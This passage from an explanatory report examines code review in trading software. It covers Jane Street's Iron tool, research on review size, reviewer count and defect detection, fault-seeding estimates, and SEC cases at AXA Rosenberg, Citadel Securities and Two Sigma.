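Compared with the draft, only Ben seems to have changed the limit, so the merge drops Ann's approved reduction without reporting a conflict. The `cr` tool avoided this by always merging from the version that reviewers had used as the base of their diffs. Iron, which replaced `cr`, does its final review check only after the merge.

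### What Iron stores for each reader

Somebody still has to review what the merge changed, and rereading Bob's whole feature would be tedious. Jane Street's designers considered the tedium a safety problem because people are bad at thinking carefully about boring things. A reviewer who has to reread 300 lines to find three new ones will probably skim.

Many review tools record which commits a person has read. This doesn't help much if a programmer later replaces those commits with new ones. Iron instead stores the content that each person has read. Jane Street's Ian Henry, who gave the 2017 talk on Iron, explained that it keeps one diff for each combination of person and feature, and that the firm calls this diff the person's "brain". For Alice and Bob, it works as follows:

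1. Alice's brain for Bob's feature is empty at first.
2. She reads Bob's diff and accepts it, and Iron adds the diff to her brain.
3. Bob corrects a line. Iron compares her brain with the feature's current diff and shows her only the correction.
4. Bob merges Carla's released work into his feature. Iron now measures his diff from the version that contains Carla's work, so Alice doesn't have to read Carla's changes. She sees only the places where the merge altered Bob's own diff.
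5. Once her brain matches the current diff, she has nothing left to read.

This addresses late edits that nobody reads, which raised the risk of a bad release to about 12% in the earlier example. If Bob changes one character after Alice's approval, her "brain", the record of what she has read, no longer matches the current diff, and Iron blocks the release until she has read the change.

However, the comparison can miss a change in the surrounding code. If Carla changed the clock in another file, Bob's diff is the same before and after the merge, so Alice has nothing new to read in Iron. But if Carla's feature puts a file under stricter review rules while Bob is editing it, Jane Street requires Bob's reviewers to reread his changes to that file under the new rules.

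Like the approval records that RTS 6 requires, a brain shows that someone accepted a diff, but not how carefully they read it. Jane Street itself argues that people have to build code, run it and explore it in their own editor to really understand it. Iron makes this easier, but a matching brain doesn't show that anyone did it.

### A conflict over a renamed value

Henry's talk includes an example in which two people edit the same line. A function runs a task at a given time, or immediately if that time has passed. In simplified form, Bob's feature turns the comparison around to make it clearer:

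```diff
- if target < now
+ if now > target
```

Alice reads this and accepts it. Meanwhile Carla renames `target` to `target_time` in the shared code. The system can't merge the two edits automatically, so Bob combines them by hand. Compared with the new shared code, his feature now looks like this:

```diff
- if target_time < now
+ if now > target_time
```

Alice's brain contains the first diff, and the feature now consists of the second. Iron compares them and produces a diff of diffs:

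```diff
- - if target < now
- + if now > target
+ - if target_time < now
+ + if now > target_time
```

The first column shows how Bob's diff has changed, and the second shows what each diff does to the code. The top two lines are what Alice approved, and the bottom two are what she has to approve now. She can see that only the name is different.

If Bob had typed `now < target_time` by mistake, the function would run future tasks immediately and put off overdue ones. The compiler would accept this, and no reviewer would see it in a system that ignored merges. In Iron, the mistake would appear in the last line.

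Even this very simple conflict takes some effort to read, and Henry said that no one likes reading diffs of diffs. Programmers faced with a complicated one often erase the feature from their brain and read it again from the beginning. To make this less common, the firm wrote a program called `patdiff4`, which compares all four versions and is meant to show each part of the change in the simplest way. Small features also help because they conflict less often, and rereading a 24-line feature takes little time. With a feature of 979 lines, a tired reviewer might be more tempted to accept a diff of diffs without understanding it.

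### How much a person can read carefully

One well-known limit of 200 to 400 lines per review comes from a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. They used a review tool made by SmartBear, which also analyzed the data and published the results. In AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, SmartBear reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per 1,000 lines in reviews longer than 200 lines. It advises reading no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after about an hour.

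SmartBear had a product to sell, and the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Conley points out in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the defect figures come from a sample of 300 reviews, 61% of which found no defects. SmartBear counted as a defect any change that wouldn't have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name could count as much as a wrong order size. The reviews also averaged 1,280 lines, so at least two-thirds of the code went through reviews longer than the recommended maximum.

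SmartBear also found that reviewers discovered defects at about the same hourly rate whatever the size of the review. This could explain why they found fewer defects per line in larger reviews, even if they stayed just as attentive. At 15 defects an hour, someone who spends an hour on 200 lines finds 75 per 1,000 lines, and someone who spends an hour on 600 lines finds 25. The second reviewer may have needed three hours. The finding on speed has a similar weakness, because people read simple code faster and simple code probably has fewer defects. The Cisco data therefore support giving reviewers enough time, but they don't show that splitting the same 600 lines into three reviews would make them safer.

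Google's programmers work well below SmartBear's limits. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, examined about 9 million changes reviewed there between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change was 24 lines, compared with 44 at the chipmaker AMD and 263 at the telecoms company Lucent in earlier research. More than a third of the changes touched a single file, and over 10% altered a single line. The median review was finished in under four hours, compared with 17.5 hours at AMD. These figures are good evidence that a very large company can work in small steps, but they don't show whether reviewers miss less. Only two of 44 programmers surveyed said the comments on a recent change had found a bug.

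*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), a controlled experiment, gives better evidence on attention. The researchers asked 106 people to review a Java change in five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They planted one bug in the first file and a different one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

| Planted bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
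|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that left out one membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing `break`, which made the program apply a second shipping charge | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount rule was statistically significant, but the one for the missing `break` was not. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. The whole change was under 320 lines, so some participants lost attention well within SmartBear's 400-line maximum. Most thought the position of the bug had made no difference to them, so reviewers may not notice when their attention drops.

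Dividing such a change into five features would let reviewers start fresh on each file, provided they didn't read all five in a row, but it would also separate files that people may need to read together. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, found signs of both problems in 330,343 changes to public projects. Each extra file in a change reduced the odds that a given file would receive any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would reduce the odds by 60%. But over 60% of the files in changes of two or three files were later part of a bug fix, compared with 35% in changes of ten files and over 59% in changes of more than twenty.

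These figures don't mean that ten files is the ideal size. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next change to it was a bug fix, whether or not the earlier change had caused the bug. By this measure, 57% of files had one. Many small changes may also be hurried repairs to files that already had problems. The researchers call the effects modest and suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context.

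### Harmless steps with a harmful total

The main danger of small features is that their diffs can give reviewers too little context. Suppose one feature makes a trading program resend an order if the exchange hasn't answered within a second. This is safe because the program checks the total limit just before every send. A month later, another feature makes sending faster by moving that check to when the program creates the order. Its diff shows that every new order still goes through the check, but doesn't include the resending code. If the exchange received the first order but was slow to answer, the firm now has two orders in the market and has counted only one against its limit.

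Splitting changes can still be worthwhile, depending on how many faults arise only from a combination of small diffs. Suppose reviewers miss 60% of the faults in large diffs and 20% of those in individual small diffs, but 95% of those that arise only from a combination. If combinations caused a quarter of all faults, reviewers of small diffs would miss about 39% overall, still fewer than the 60% missed in large diffs. Small diffs would lose their advantage only if combinations caused more than about 53% of the faults. These percentages are invented, and a firm would have to plant faults of both kinds to measure its own.

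Small adjustments to settings can also add up to a material change, as ESMA warns. If a desk raises a limit of 10,000 shares by 10% ten times, the limit ends up at about 25,900. Each reviewer sees a modest increase on the current figure, and nobody approves the full increase from 10,000 to 25,900.

Jane Street's *Designing a code review tool part 2 patches or diffs* explains why the firm at first preferred to read the difference between two points in a program's history instead of each patch in turn. Such a diff has the advantage of showing the combined result of all the steps, leaving out any later reversed. A firm that works in small features could still get this view by having someone compare its limits and order-sending code with the version from three or six months earlier.

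The seconder solves part of this problem by reading the whole feature and seeing how its files fit together, whereas a file reviewer may see only one of them. Seconders also help authors divide large changes, so they often know what the rest of a chain will do. But they don't read the whole system. In the resending example, the seconder of the second feature would have to remember the first or search for every piece of code that sends orders. A file reviewer who has read every change to the order-sending file for years might be more likely to remember the first feature. Iron compares each person's reading with one feature at a time, so its record doesn't help either of them.

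Tests are more useful here because they run the combined program. A property-based test of the total limit could catch the double order if its generator includes late responses from the exchange.

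## Required reviewers: how many, who, and how independent

A test can miss the double order in the resending example, and the seconder may not know about the older feature. Jane Street raises the number of reviewers to three for every file on the critical path. The extra reviewers add less safety if all three tend to miss the same things.

### Who has to read a change

Jane Street at first reviewed critical-path code very strictly and didn't review the rest. It came to see this as a mistake, because some of the unreviewed code got so bad that programmers later had to clean it up. In a 2013 blog post, the firm said a good baseline rule is that at least one person besides the author should read every change.

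Iron lets the firm set a different standard, called a scrutiny, for each part of the code. A scrutiny has a name, a description of what reviewers should look for, a required number of reviewers, and a level, which is a whole number that indicates how strict the review should be. The firm's 2014 account describes two styles of review:

| | Critical path | Trading desks' display tools |
|---|---|---|
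| Seconder | Acts as a kind of co-designer, and approves only when ready to defend the feature | Checks the style and whether the change is roughly sensible |
| File reviewers | Three for each file, who start after the seconder has finished | Optional and rare |
| What they read for | Style, clarity, correctness, tests and documentation, in minute detail | Obvious problems |

If a file moves to a higher level, its reviewers have to read the whole file again. Suppose a desk's tool displays suggested prices, and the firm later wants a trading program to use the same file to set its offers. The earlier reviewer only had to decide whether the code was good enough for a trader who would notice an absurd price. Reviewing only the latest edit would leave most of the file unchecked against the stricter standard.

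The firm lists file reviewers in special files stored with the code. Jane Street explained in the 2017 talk that these files can also require a certain number of people from a group rather than named individuals. An author may be able to pick a friendly seconder, but has much less influence over who reviews the files. The firm has to control who can edit the lists, because deleting a reviewer's name removes that person's check. Iron blocks a release until every required reviewer has finished, so nobody can skip a required reviewer because the desk is in a hurry.

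These accounts date from 2013 to 2017, and only the first two give the number three. In 2017 Ian Henry said that a very important file might need more than one person who knows it well enough to review it. Later accounts have less detail. In *Building AI-Powered Developer Tools at Jane Street*, Crepezzi (2025) mentions that the firm wanted to use language models to help select reviewers. The published summary of Minsky's 2026 talk gives no number of reviewers. Jane Street no longer releases Iron's code, so outsiders can't look up the current rules there. The firm may still require three reviewers, but the evidence for that is about twelve years old.

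### What a second and third reviewer add

Suppose each reviewer finds 30% of the faults, and one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with another's. The first reviewer leaves 70% of the faults, the second leaves 70% of those, or 49% of the total, and the third leaves 34%. In general, if each of *n* reviewers finds a share *d* of the faults, together they find 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ of them.

Now suppose that all reviewers miss the same half of the faults, and each finds 60% of the rest. One reviewer still finds 30% of all faults, so a firm that tested its reviewers one at a time would notice no difference, but extra reviewers now help much less.

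| Reviewers | Faults found if misses are unrelated | Faults found if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

If every bad change contains one fault, and reviewers reject any change in which they find one, three reviewers let through 34% of bad changes in the first case and 53% in the second. Their approval is a real check in the first case, but no number of similar reviewers would make it one in the second, because half the bad changes would always pass.

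Adding one reviewer with a different blind spot would help more than adding two with the same one. Suppose the first reviewer can't see half of the faults and finds 30% of them all. Two more equally good reviewers with the same blind spot would raise the share found to 47%. One equally good reviewer with an unrelated blind spot would raise it to 51%, and one who can see exactly the half that the first can't would raise it to 60%.

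### Why reviewers miss the same faults

A whole group of reviewers can share a misconception, just as the author and approver both mistook pence for pounds, especially if they learned about the market from the same colleagues or documents. Suppose an author believes that an exchange cancels all open orders at the close, but it keeps some overnight. The author's program clears its list of open orders every evening, so the next morning it may exceed its limit because it doesn't count the orders the exchange kept. Four programmers with the same belief could read the change perfectly and still approve it, while a trader who had once been surprised by an overnight order might object at once.

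Reviewers also work from the same diff and the same description of the feature, so they may all overlook the same unchanged file.

A further handicap is that the seconder is often a full collaborator on the change, according to Jane Street's *Ironing out your development style*. A collaborator understands the code well but probably also accepts the assumptions behind it. File reviewers are usually further from the design, though one of them may have written the original file.

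An author's explanations may also spread such assumptions. In SmartBear's study at Cisco, authors annotated their changes for the reviewers in about 15% of reviews, and the reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. AgileConnection points out that authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have made reviewers less critical. Conley favours the second explanation, but the Cisco data can't show which is right. A firm could test this by planting the same faults in changes with and without notes.

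Reviewers may also rely on each other. A seconder knows that three more people will read the file, and the last file reviewer knows that others have already approved it. Each can reasonably think that another careful hour would add little, and if a fault gets through, they share the blame. If a reviewer working alone finds 30% of faults, but each of three reviewers in a group finds only 15%, the group finds 39%, not much more than the one working alone. If each finds less than about 11%, the group finds fewer faults than one reviewer would alone. AI Engineer (2026) reports a similar concern about people who skim a change after AI reviewers have commented on it.

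A firm could give each reviewer a separate responsibility, such as limits, failures or tests, so that none of them could assume a colleague was covering it. But then only one person would look for each kind of fault, and everyone might miss a fault outside those areas.

### Teams of one, two and four

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested team size on a real project at Lucent. Over 18 months, developers carried out 88 inspections of a new compiler for telephone-switch software, usually about 300 lines at a time. The researchers randomly chose teams of one, two or four reviewers from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Reviewers first read the code alone, then met to agree on a list of defects. For some pieces of code, two teams held separate inspections.

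Single reviewers found fewer defects per 1,000 lines than teams of two, but the researchers found no difference between teams of two and four. Splitting four people into two separate pairs didn't help either. Four reviewers took significantly more working time than two.

This result is puzzling. In the typical team, no two reviewers listed the same defect, and members of large teams each found about as many defects as members of small ones, so teams of four should have found about twice as many as teams of two. Porter and colleagues suggest that large teams may have dismissed real defects at the meeting, since they rejected more of their members' suspicions than small teams did. If so, Jane Street may lose fewer defects this way, because someone has to resolve its reviewers' written comments before the release.

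Chance is another possible explanation. The comparison used seven one-person inspections, 26 by teams of two and 13 by teams of four, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for the largest teams. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) reports large unexplained variation and concludes that other factors must have affected the results.

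Older data from more than 6,000 inspections favour larger teams. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) reproduces these detection rates from a 1993 study by Weller, presumably in errors per 100 lines:

| Speed of preparation | Teams of three | Teams of four |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 lines an hour | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 200 lines an hour or more | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Three people who prepared slowly found almost as many errors as four who prepared quickly, so a firm that can't spare a fourth reviewer might do nearly as well by giving three reviewers more time. However, nothing suggests that Weller assigned the teams at random. If managers put more people on riskier code, larger teams would have found more errors because there were more to find.

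*Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) found that two to four reviewers is best, considering effort and duration, and that there is little benefit beyond seven. These figures come from a computer model and depend on its assumptions about how much reviewers overlap. The evidence is fairly strong for a second reviewer and mixed for a third and fourth.

### Reviewed code and later defects

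Firms care most about the faults that remain after release. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) examined four releases of three open-source projects. It compared the share of reviewed changes in each component with the number of defects fixed there in the six months after release. After allowing for factors such as size and earlier defects, it found that components with a higher share of reviewed changes had significantly fewer defects in two of the four releases.

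Complete coverage was no guarantee. The counts for three of the releases make it possible to compare fully reviewed components with the others:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with later defects | Other components with later defects |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

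Fully reviewed components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK they had more, but this probably doesn't mean review did harm. Only eight of ITK's 352 changes lacked a review, so many of the "other" components may not have changed, which would explain why they had so few new defects.

McIntosh and colleagues then found more defects in components where many changes had drawn no comments. In Qt 5.0.0, their model predicted five additional defects where at least 84% of the changes had been approved only by the people who wrote them.

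*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) could not confirm these links. It repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended heavily on which other factors the models included, and models without any review measures fitted the data as well or better. Changes without discussion tended to be in files with many past defects, and past defects predicted later ones. The lack of discussion may therefore have been a sign of neglected files rather than a cause of new defects.

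The two studies give little support to the idea that a firm can judge its safety by counting approvals. They also do not show that review is useless, because projects that review nearly everything have few unreviewed changes for comparison.

The reviewers' knowledge may be a better guide. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) added expertise to the earlier analysis and found that it was linked to quality. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* found that in six releases of Qt and OpenStack, modules with a larger share of inexpert reviewers were more likely to have defects after release. These are also correlations, but they support Jane Street's practice of assigning people to files they know.

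### What reviewers comment on

Most review comments don't concern bugs. In the Lucent experiment, 18% of the issues recorded at meetings were true defects, 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% required no change. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) found in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* that only about 15% of comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. They argued that reviews often miss functional problems that should block a change, and that reviewing requires particular skills.

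Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects that the 15% figure doesn't measure the share of bugs that reviewers find. A reviewer who writes 20 comments on a change with three bugs, and points out each bug in one comment, has found every bug even though only 15% of the comments are about bugs. A reviewer who writes only two comments on a change with ten bugs, each pointing out a different bug, has missed 80% of them. The figure does show that reviewers spend much of their effort on other matters, some of which a formatting tool could handle.

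Bacchelli and Bird studied teams at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* and found that reviews were less about defects than people expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs write in *Critique* that the main goal of review at Google is to make code more readable and easier to maintain. These benefits can be valuable to a trading firm, which has a problem if a program goes wrong while the only person who understands it is on holiday.

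Review can also prevent faults before anyone reads the code. Henry suggested that authors may do a better job because they worry about what the reviewer will think. In the earlier formula, this lowers *p*, the share of submitted changes that are bad, even if reviewers never reject a change. But the effect may fade if authors learn that nobody reads closely.

One reviewer may be enough for these purposes. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports an average of one or two reviewers per request in open-source projects. But a reviewer can learn a lot from a change and still approve a limit that is ten times too high.

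*Some notes on code review* (Musings on computer systems, 2021) argues that reviewers in a healthy project needn't search for every bug. For example, a reviewer who suspects a mistake at the edge of a range should check that a test covers that case and request one if none does. But if programmers can't test the code adequately, the essay says the reviewer should check it at least as carefully as the author did. This probably applies to some trading code, because a test can't fully reproduce how other traders will react to an order.

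### Planted faults

A firm can estimate how many real faults its reviewers miss by planting faults in the code before review. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with nine real ones. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 60% of each, so there were about 15 real faults and about six remain.

With only 20 planted faults, this estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real faults between 12 and 23. The assumption that planted and real faults are equally hard to find matters even more. Reviewers probably find an invented fault, such as a reversed comparison, more easily than a wrong belief about an exchange, which is another reason to copy faults from real incidents. The firm should also plant the faults in a copy of the code that nobody can release.

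Published error-detection rates vary widely. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), individuals found 51% and 66% of the planted errors in two spreadsheet studies. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers without a checklist found 42.8% of the 18 errors planted in a piece of code, and reviewers with one found 34.5%. The study also compared teams of one to four, but it had only one team of each size for each method, so it can't show how team size affects detection.

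Planted faults can also reveal shared blind spots. Suppose three reviewers each find half of 20 planted faults. If their misses were unrelated, all three would miss about one fault in eight, or two or three of the 20. If all three missed the same eight, the firm would know that they share trouble with some kinds of fault, and it could look for a reviewer who finds those.

### Estimating unseen faults from overlap

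A firm can estimate how many faults remain in code, without planting any, by asking two people to review it separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds eight faults, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's eight, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all faults. Six would then be about half of the total, so the code would have about 12 faults. Together the reviewers found ten, which leaves about two.

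In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 8 × 6 / 4. With numbers this small, a single shared fault makes a large difference:

| Faults on both lists | Estimated total | Different faults found | Estimated number unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 9 | 0.6 |

The method assumes that the reviewers work independently, that all faults are equally easy to find, that every reported fault is real, and that the firm can tell when two comments describe the same fault. Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the code had another 12 faults that neither reviewer could see, their lists would be the same, but 14 faults would remain instead of two. If the reviewers concentrated on different parts of the code, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

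Porter and colleagues tried methods of this kind at Lucent and gave them up, partly because reviewers often found no defects in common, which would mean dividing by zero. Jane Street's normal process would cause a similar problem, because file reviewers start only after the seconder has finished, and by then the author may have fixed everything the seconder found. To use the method, the firm would have to give two people the same version and keep each from seeing the other's comments until both had finished.

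## What reviewed code can still get wrong

A firm that plants faults to test its reviewers learns only about the kinds of mistake it has thought to plant. Regulators' orders describe mistakes that got past the checks at real firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought all three of these cases:

| Firm | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | Code failed to convert decimals to percentages | April 2007 to autumn 2009 | $216.8 million in client losses, which the firm repaid, and a $25 million penalty |
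| Citadel Securities | A program updated the firm's position too late | September 2015 to September 2020 | $7 million penalty |
| Two Sigma | An employee allegedly made unapproved changes to models | November 2021 to August 2023 | At least $165 million in harm to clients, which the firm repaid, and $90 million in penalties |

The firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC doesn't report the firms' programming languages or the size of the faulty changes, so deciding which practice would have caught each fault is a matter of judgment. The cases also can't show how often reviews fail, because faults that reviewers catch don't lead to SEC orders.

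### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg used a computer model to invest clients' money, largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the model had three parts. The Alpha Model evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated the risks specific to each share and the "common factor" risks that affect many shares, such as those of an industry or a country. The Optimizer balanced the results of the other two and recommended a portfolio.

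In April 2007 the firm started using a new Risk Model. Some parts of it sent percentages to the Optimizer and others sent decimals, and the code linking the two programs failed to convert the decimals. If the Optimizer simply added a share's industry risk of 20% to its specific risk of 30%, industry risk would make up 40% of the total. If it received the industry risk as 0.2 and the specific risk as 30, industry risk would make up less than 1%. The SEC found that the error effectively eliminated common factor risks from the model, and clients complained that their portfolios were too heavily invested in certain industries.

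The firm had tested the new Risk Model and run simulations before using it. But two programmers had written most of the linking code, and nobody independent checked their work. Only a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code. An employee found the error in June 2009, when he compared the 2007 version with a newer one and got unexpected results.

Separate types for percentages and fractions would probably have caught this error before the program ran, if the programmers had used them in both the Risk Model and the Optimizer. If the Risk Model sent its results as a file of plain numbers, somebody would still have had to assign each number the right unit when the Optimizer read it. An independent reviewer might have noticed the missing conversion, but only if they knew which parts sent decimals.

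A tester could have exposed the error without that knowledge. Doubling the industry risk in the example should raise the total from 50 to 70, but with the error the total rises only from 30.2 to 30.4. A test requiring a large increase in industry risk to noticeably change the recommended portfolio would therefore have failed.

None of these practices would have dealt with the concealment that followed. A senior official told the employees who knew about the error to keep quiet and to leave it in place until the next version of the Risk Model. The SEC also brought a case against Barr Rosenberg, the model's creator, for concealing the error. On September 24, 2009, the firm's Investment Committee authorized the correction, but some members didn't know about the error or that the change was meant to fix it, so they could hardly judge the fix.

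Jane Street's two-stage process for fixing bugs would have made the error harder to hide, because the first stage adds a test that shows the wrong behaviour to everyone who reviews the fix. But a programmer ordered to keep quiet could leave out the test, and a reviewer who didn't know about the error would have no reason to ask for it.

### Late positions at Citadel Securities

Citadel Securities trades for itself and fills orders for other brokers. US rules require it to mark each order to sell shares. The mark is "long" if the firm has a net long position, meaning roughly that it owns more of the shares than it owes. Otherwise the mark is "short", or "short exempt" in special cases. Regulators use the marks to police short selling.

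The firm filled some clients' buy orders by buying shares in the market and immediately selling them to the client at the same price. It could split one large order into hundreds of small ones, and some clients wanted a single report at the end instead of one for each trade. According to the SEC (2023), the firm therefore held back the data on each trade with the client. But the system that calculated the firm's own position needed that data, so for minutes, and sometimes hours, it counted shares the firm no longer owned.

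In an invented example, the firm starts with no shares in a company:

| Event | True position | Position in the system |
|---|---|---|
| The firm buys 1,000 shares in the market | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| It sells them to the client | 0 | 1,000 |
| It prepares to sell 500 shares for itself | 0, so the sale is short | 1,000, so the system marks the sale long |

When the client was selling, the figure was too low instead, and the system could mark a long sale as short. The SEC estimates that the firm mismarked millions of orders. The error didn't benefit the firm or affect its handling of client orders, but the firm gave regulators trading data with the wrong marks.

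FI Desk's *Coding error triggers US$7 million fine for Citadel* quotes the firm's statement that the error affected a "de minimis", or negligible, percentage of its order markings. At a firm that handled about 22% of US share trading in 2023, an error can affect a negligible percentage of orders and still lead to a fine of that size. Rare errors are hard to find by sampling. If one order in 10,000 has the wrong mark, someone who checks 1,000 random orders has less than a 10% chance of finding an error.

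Citadel Securities had more checks on this code than AXA Rosenberg had on its link. Its procedures required a yearly review of the order-marking system, including the programming logic. Two automatic tools also compared the marks with a separately calculated position, one during the day and one at the end of the day. Staff found the error only after five years, during an internal compliance review in September 2020, and fixed it three business days later.

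The SEC doesn't explain why the two tools missed the error. If the separately calculated position relied on the same delayed data, both figures would have been wrong in the same way, and the marks would have appeared correct. The firm had another source of trade data, because it reported each client trade to FINRA immediately. A test that compared the system's position with the starting position plus all trades reported to FINRA so far would probably have exposed the error, if it included a client who wanted delayed reports.

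A reviewer could easily have missed the error in a small diff. The diff might have shown only that the program now held back some data, while the code that marked orders stayed the same in another file. If so, the reviewer responsible for the order-marking file would never have received the change. Types would have helped only if programmers had already given a trade and its report different types, so that delaying the report did not affect the position. The firm's eventual fix separated the two, and its systems now update the position immediately and delay only the report.

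### Changes outside the approved process at Two Sigma

At AXA Rosenberg and Citadel Securities, the fault was in the code. At Two Sigma, an investment firm that manages more than $60 billion, people could change model parameters outside the approved process. Parameters are numbers that control how a program behaves, such as how much weight it gives a forecast. A firm that reviews only code won't notice when someone changes them.

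The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that a former Two Sigma employee secretly changed at least 14 models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of the firm's other models, while he told the firm that their forecasts were unique. The SEC says he received millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. He also faces criminal charges.

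Copied forecasts are dangerous because the firm believes it is spreading its risk when it isn't. Suppose two models each typically gain or lose $1 million a day. If their results are unrelated, together they typically gain or lose about $1.4 million, because a gain in one often offsets a loss in the other. If one copies the other, they typically gain or lose $2 million. The SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations that it hadn't intended.

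Types couldn't have prevented this, since the altered parameters could all have been valid numbers. Required review would have been the most direct protection, because the employee would have had to deceive a reviewer or persuade one to help. The reviewer's pay should not also have depended on the model. A daily automatic check could also have helped, by raising an alarm if the forecasts of two models that were supposed to differ became too similar. This check would work however the change was made, but someone who knew the threshold could stay just below it, and the forecasts of unaltered models may also become similar during a crisis.

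Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that Two Sigma took four years to address vulnerabilities its employees had noticed. The SEC announced the settlement in January 2025, so employees must have noticed them before the first alleged change in November 2021. The SEC also accused the firm of breaking a rule that protects whistleblowers. Review before release lets someone stop a new change, but it doesn't force managers to fix a fault already in the live system.

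### Putting settings and limits under review

Jane Street partly addresses this problem by requiring review of configuration files and trading limits. In the 2017 talk, Jane Street explained that the people who understand when a setting may change have to see every change to it. Under such a rule, nobody could quietly change a model's parameters if they were among the reviewed files.

Mandatory review protects the firm only if the live program takes its settings from the reviewed version. A programmer who can write directly to the database that holds those settings can bypass review. As a safeguard, the program could compute a fingerprint of its settings, a short code that changes if any setting does, and trade only if that fingerprint matches the approved version's. The same method can confirm that every server runs the approved code, which matters because Knight Capital's 2012 loss resulted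 from a deployment failure.

Reviewers also need to know what a new number will do. A diff that changes a parameter from 0.15 to 0.20 is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the program will trade slightly more or ten times as much. The author could run the program on a past day's market data with the old and new values and attach the difference in its orders, much as an expect test shows how a code change alters a program's output. The reviewer would then see the effect on that day, though it might differ in a more turbulent market.

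Traders sometimes have to change settings faster than people can review them, for example to widen the gap between buying and selling prices when the market suddenly falls. Reviewers could approve a range for each setting in advance and let the trader choose any value within it. They would then have to consider how the settings work together, because a combination can be dangerous even if each value is acceptable. Ten settings have 1,024 combinations even if each is only ever at the top or bottom of its range.

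Machine learning makes code review harder because a trained model may contain millions of parameters that no person chose and no reviewer can check by reading a diff. Reviewers can still read the training code, check which data it uses and test the model's forecasts, but their approval depends mostly on those tests.

### Correct code and a losing strategy

The strategy may be bad even if the code and its settings are exactly as the firm intended. For example, reviewers can confirm that the program withdraws its offers on time under the one-second rule for old prices. But if rivals react to news within a tenth of a second, they can trade against the firm's outdated offers for the other nine tenths, and the firm would lose money.

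To judge the number, reviewers would need to know how quickly prices move and how fast rivals are. A trader may know this better than a programmer, which is a good reason to include traders among the reviewers.

Firms usually test a strategy on past market data, but a worthless strategy can pass by luck. If a firm tests 100 worthless strategies and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. A reviewer who sees only the code and results of one of those five cannot tell that it passed by luck. The reviewer would have to ask how many other strategies the firm tried.

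Firms can also blame the strategy or the market for losses caused by a coding error. AXA Rosenberg told clients that market volatility explained its poor results, which was hard to rule out during a financial crisis. Consultants later found that the error had caused losses in 608 of 1,421 client portfolios, or 43%. A fault that disables a risk control doesn't lose money every time, because an unintended bet can also pay off. Profits and losses are therefore a slow and unreliable way to find coding errors.

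### Correct code and the law

A program can also do what the firm wants and still break the law. The fault at Citadel Securities violated a legal rule about marks that customers never saw, while the program still filled orders and sent reports when clients wanted them. A firm can write such a rule as an invariant, because the correct mark depends mainly on facts its own systems hold, such as the number of shares it owns.

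Rules against market manipulation are much harder to write this way because they can depend on why a firm trades and how its trades affect prices. A program may sell shares to reduce the firm's risk, or to push down an index so that the firm profits from a larger bet on its fall. The code that sends the orders could be the same in both cases.

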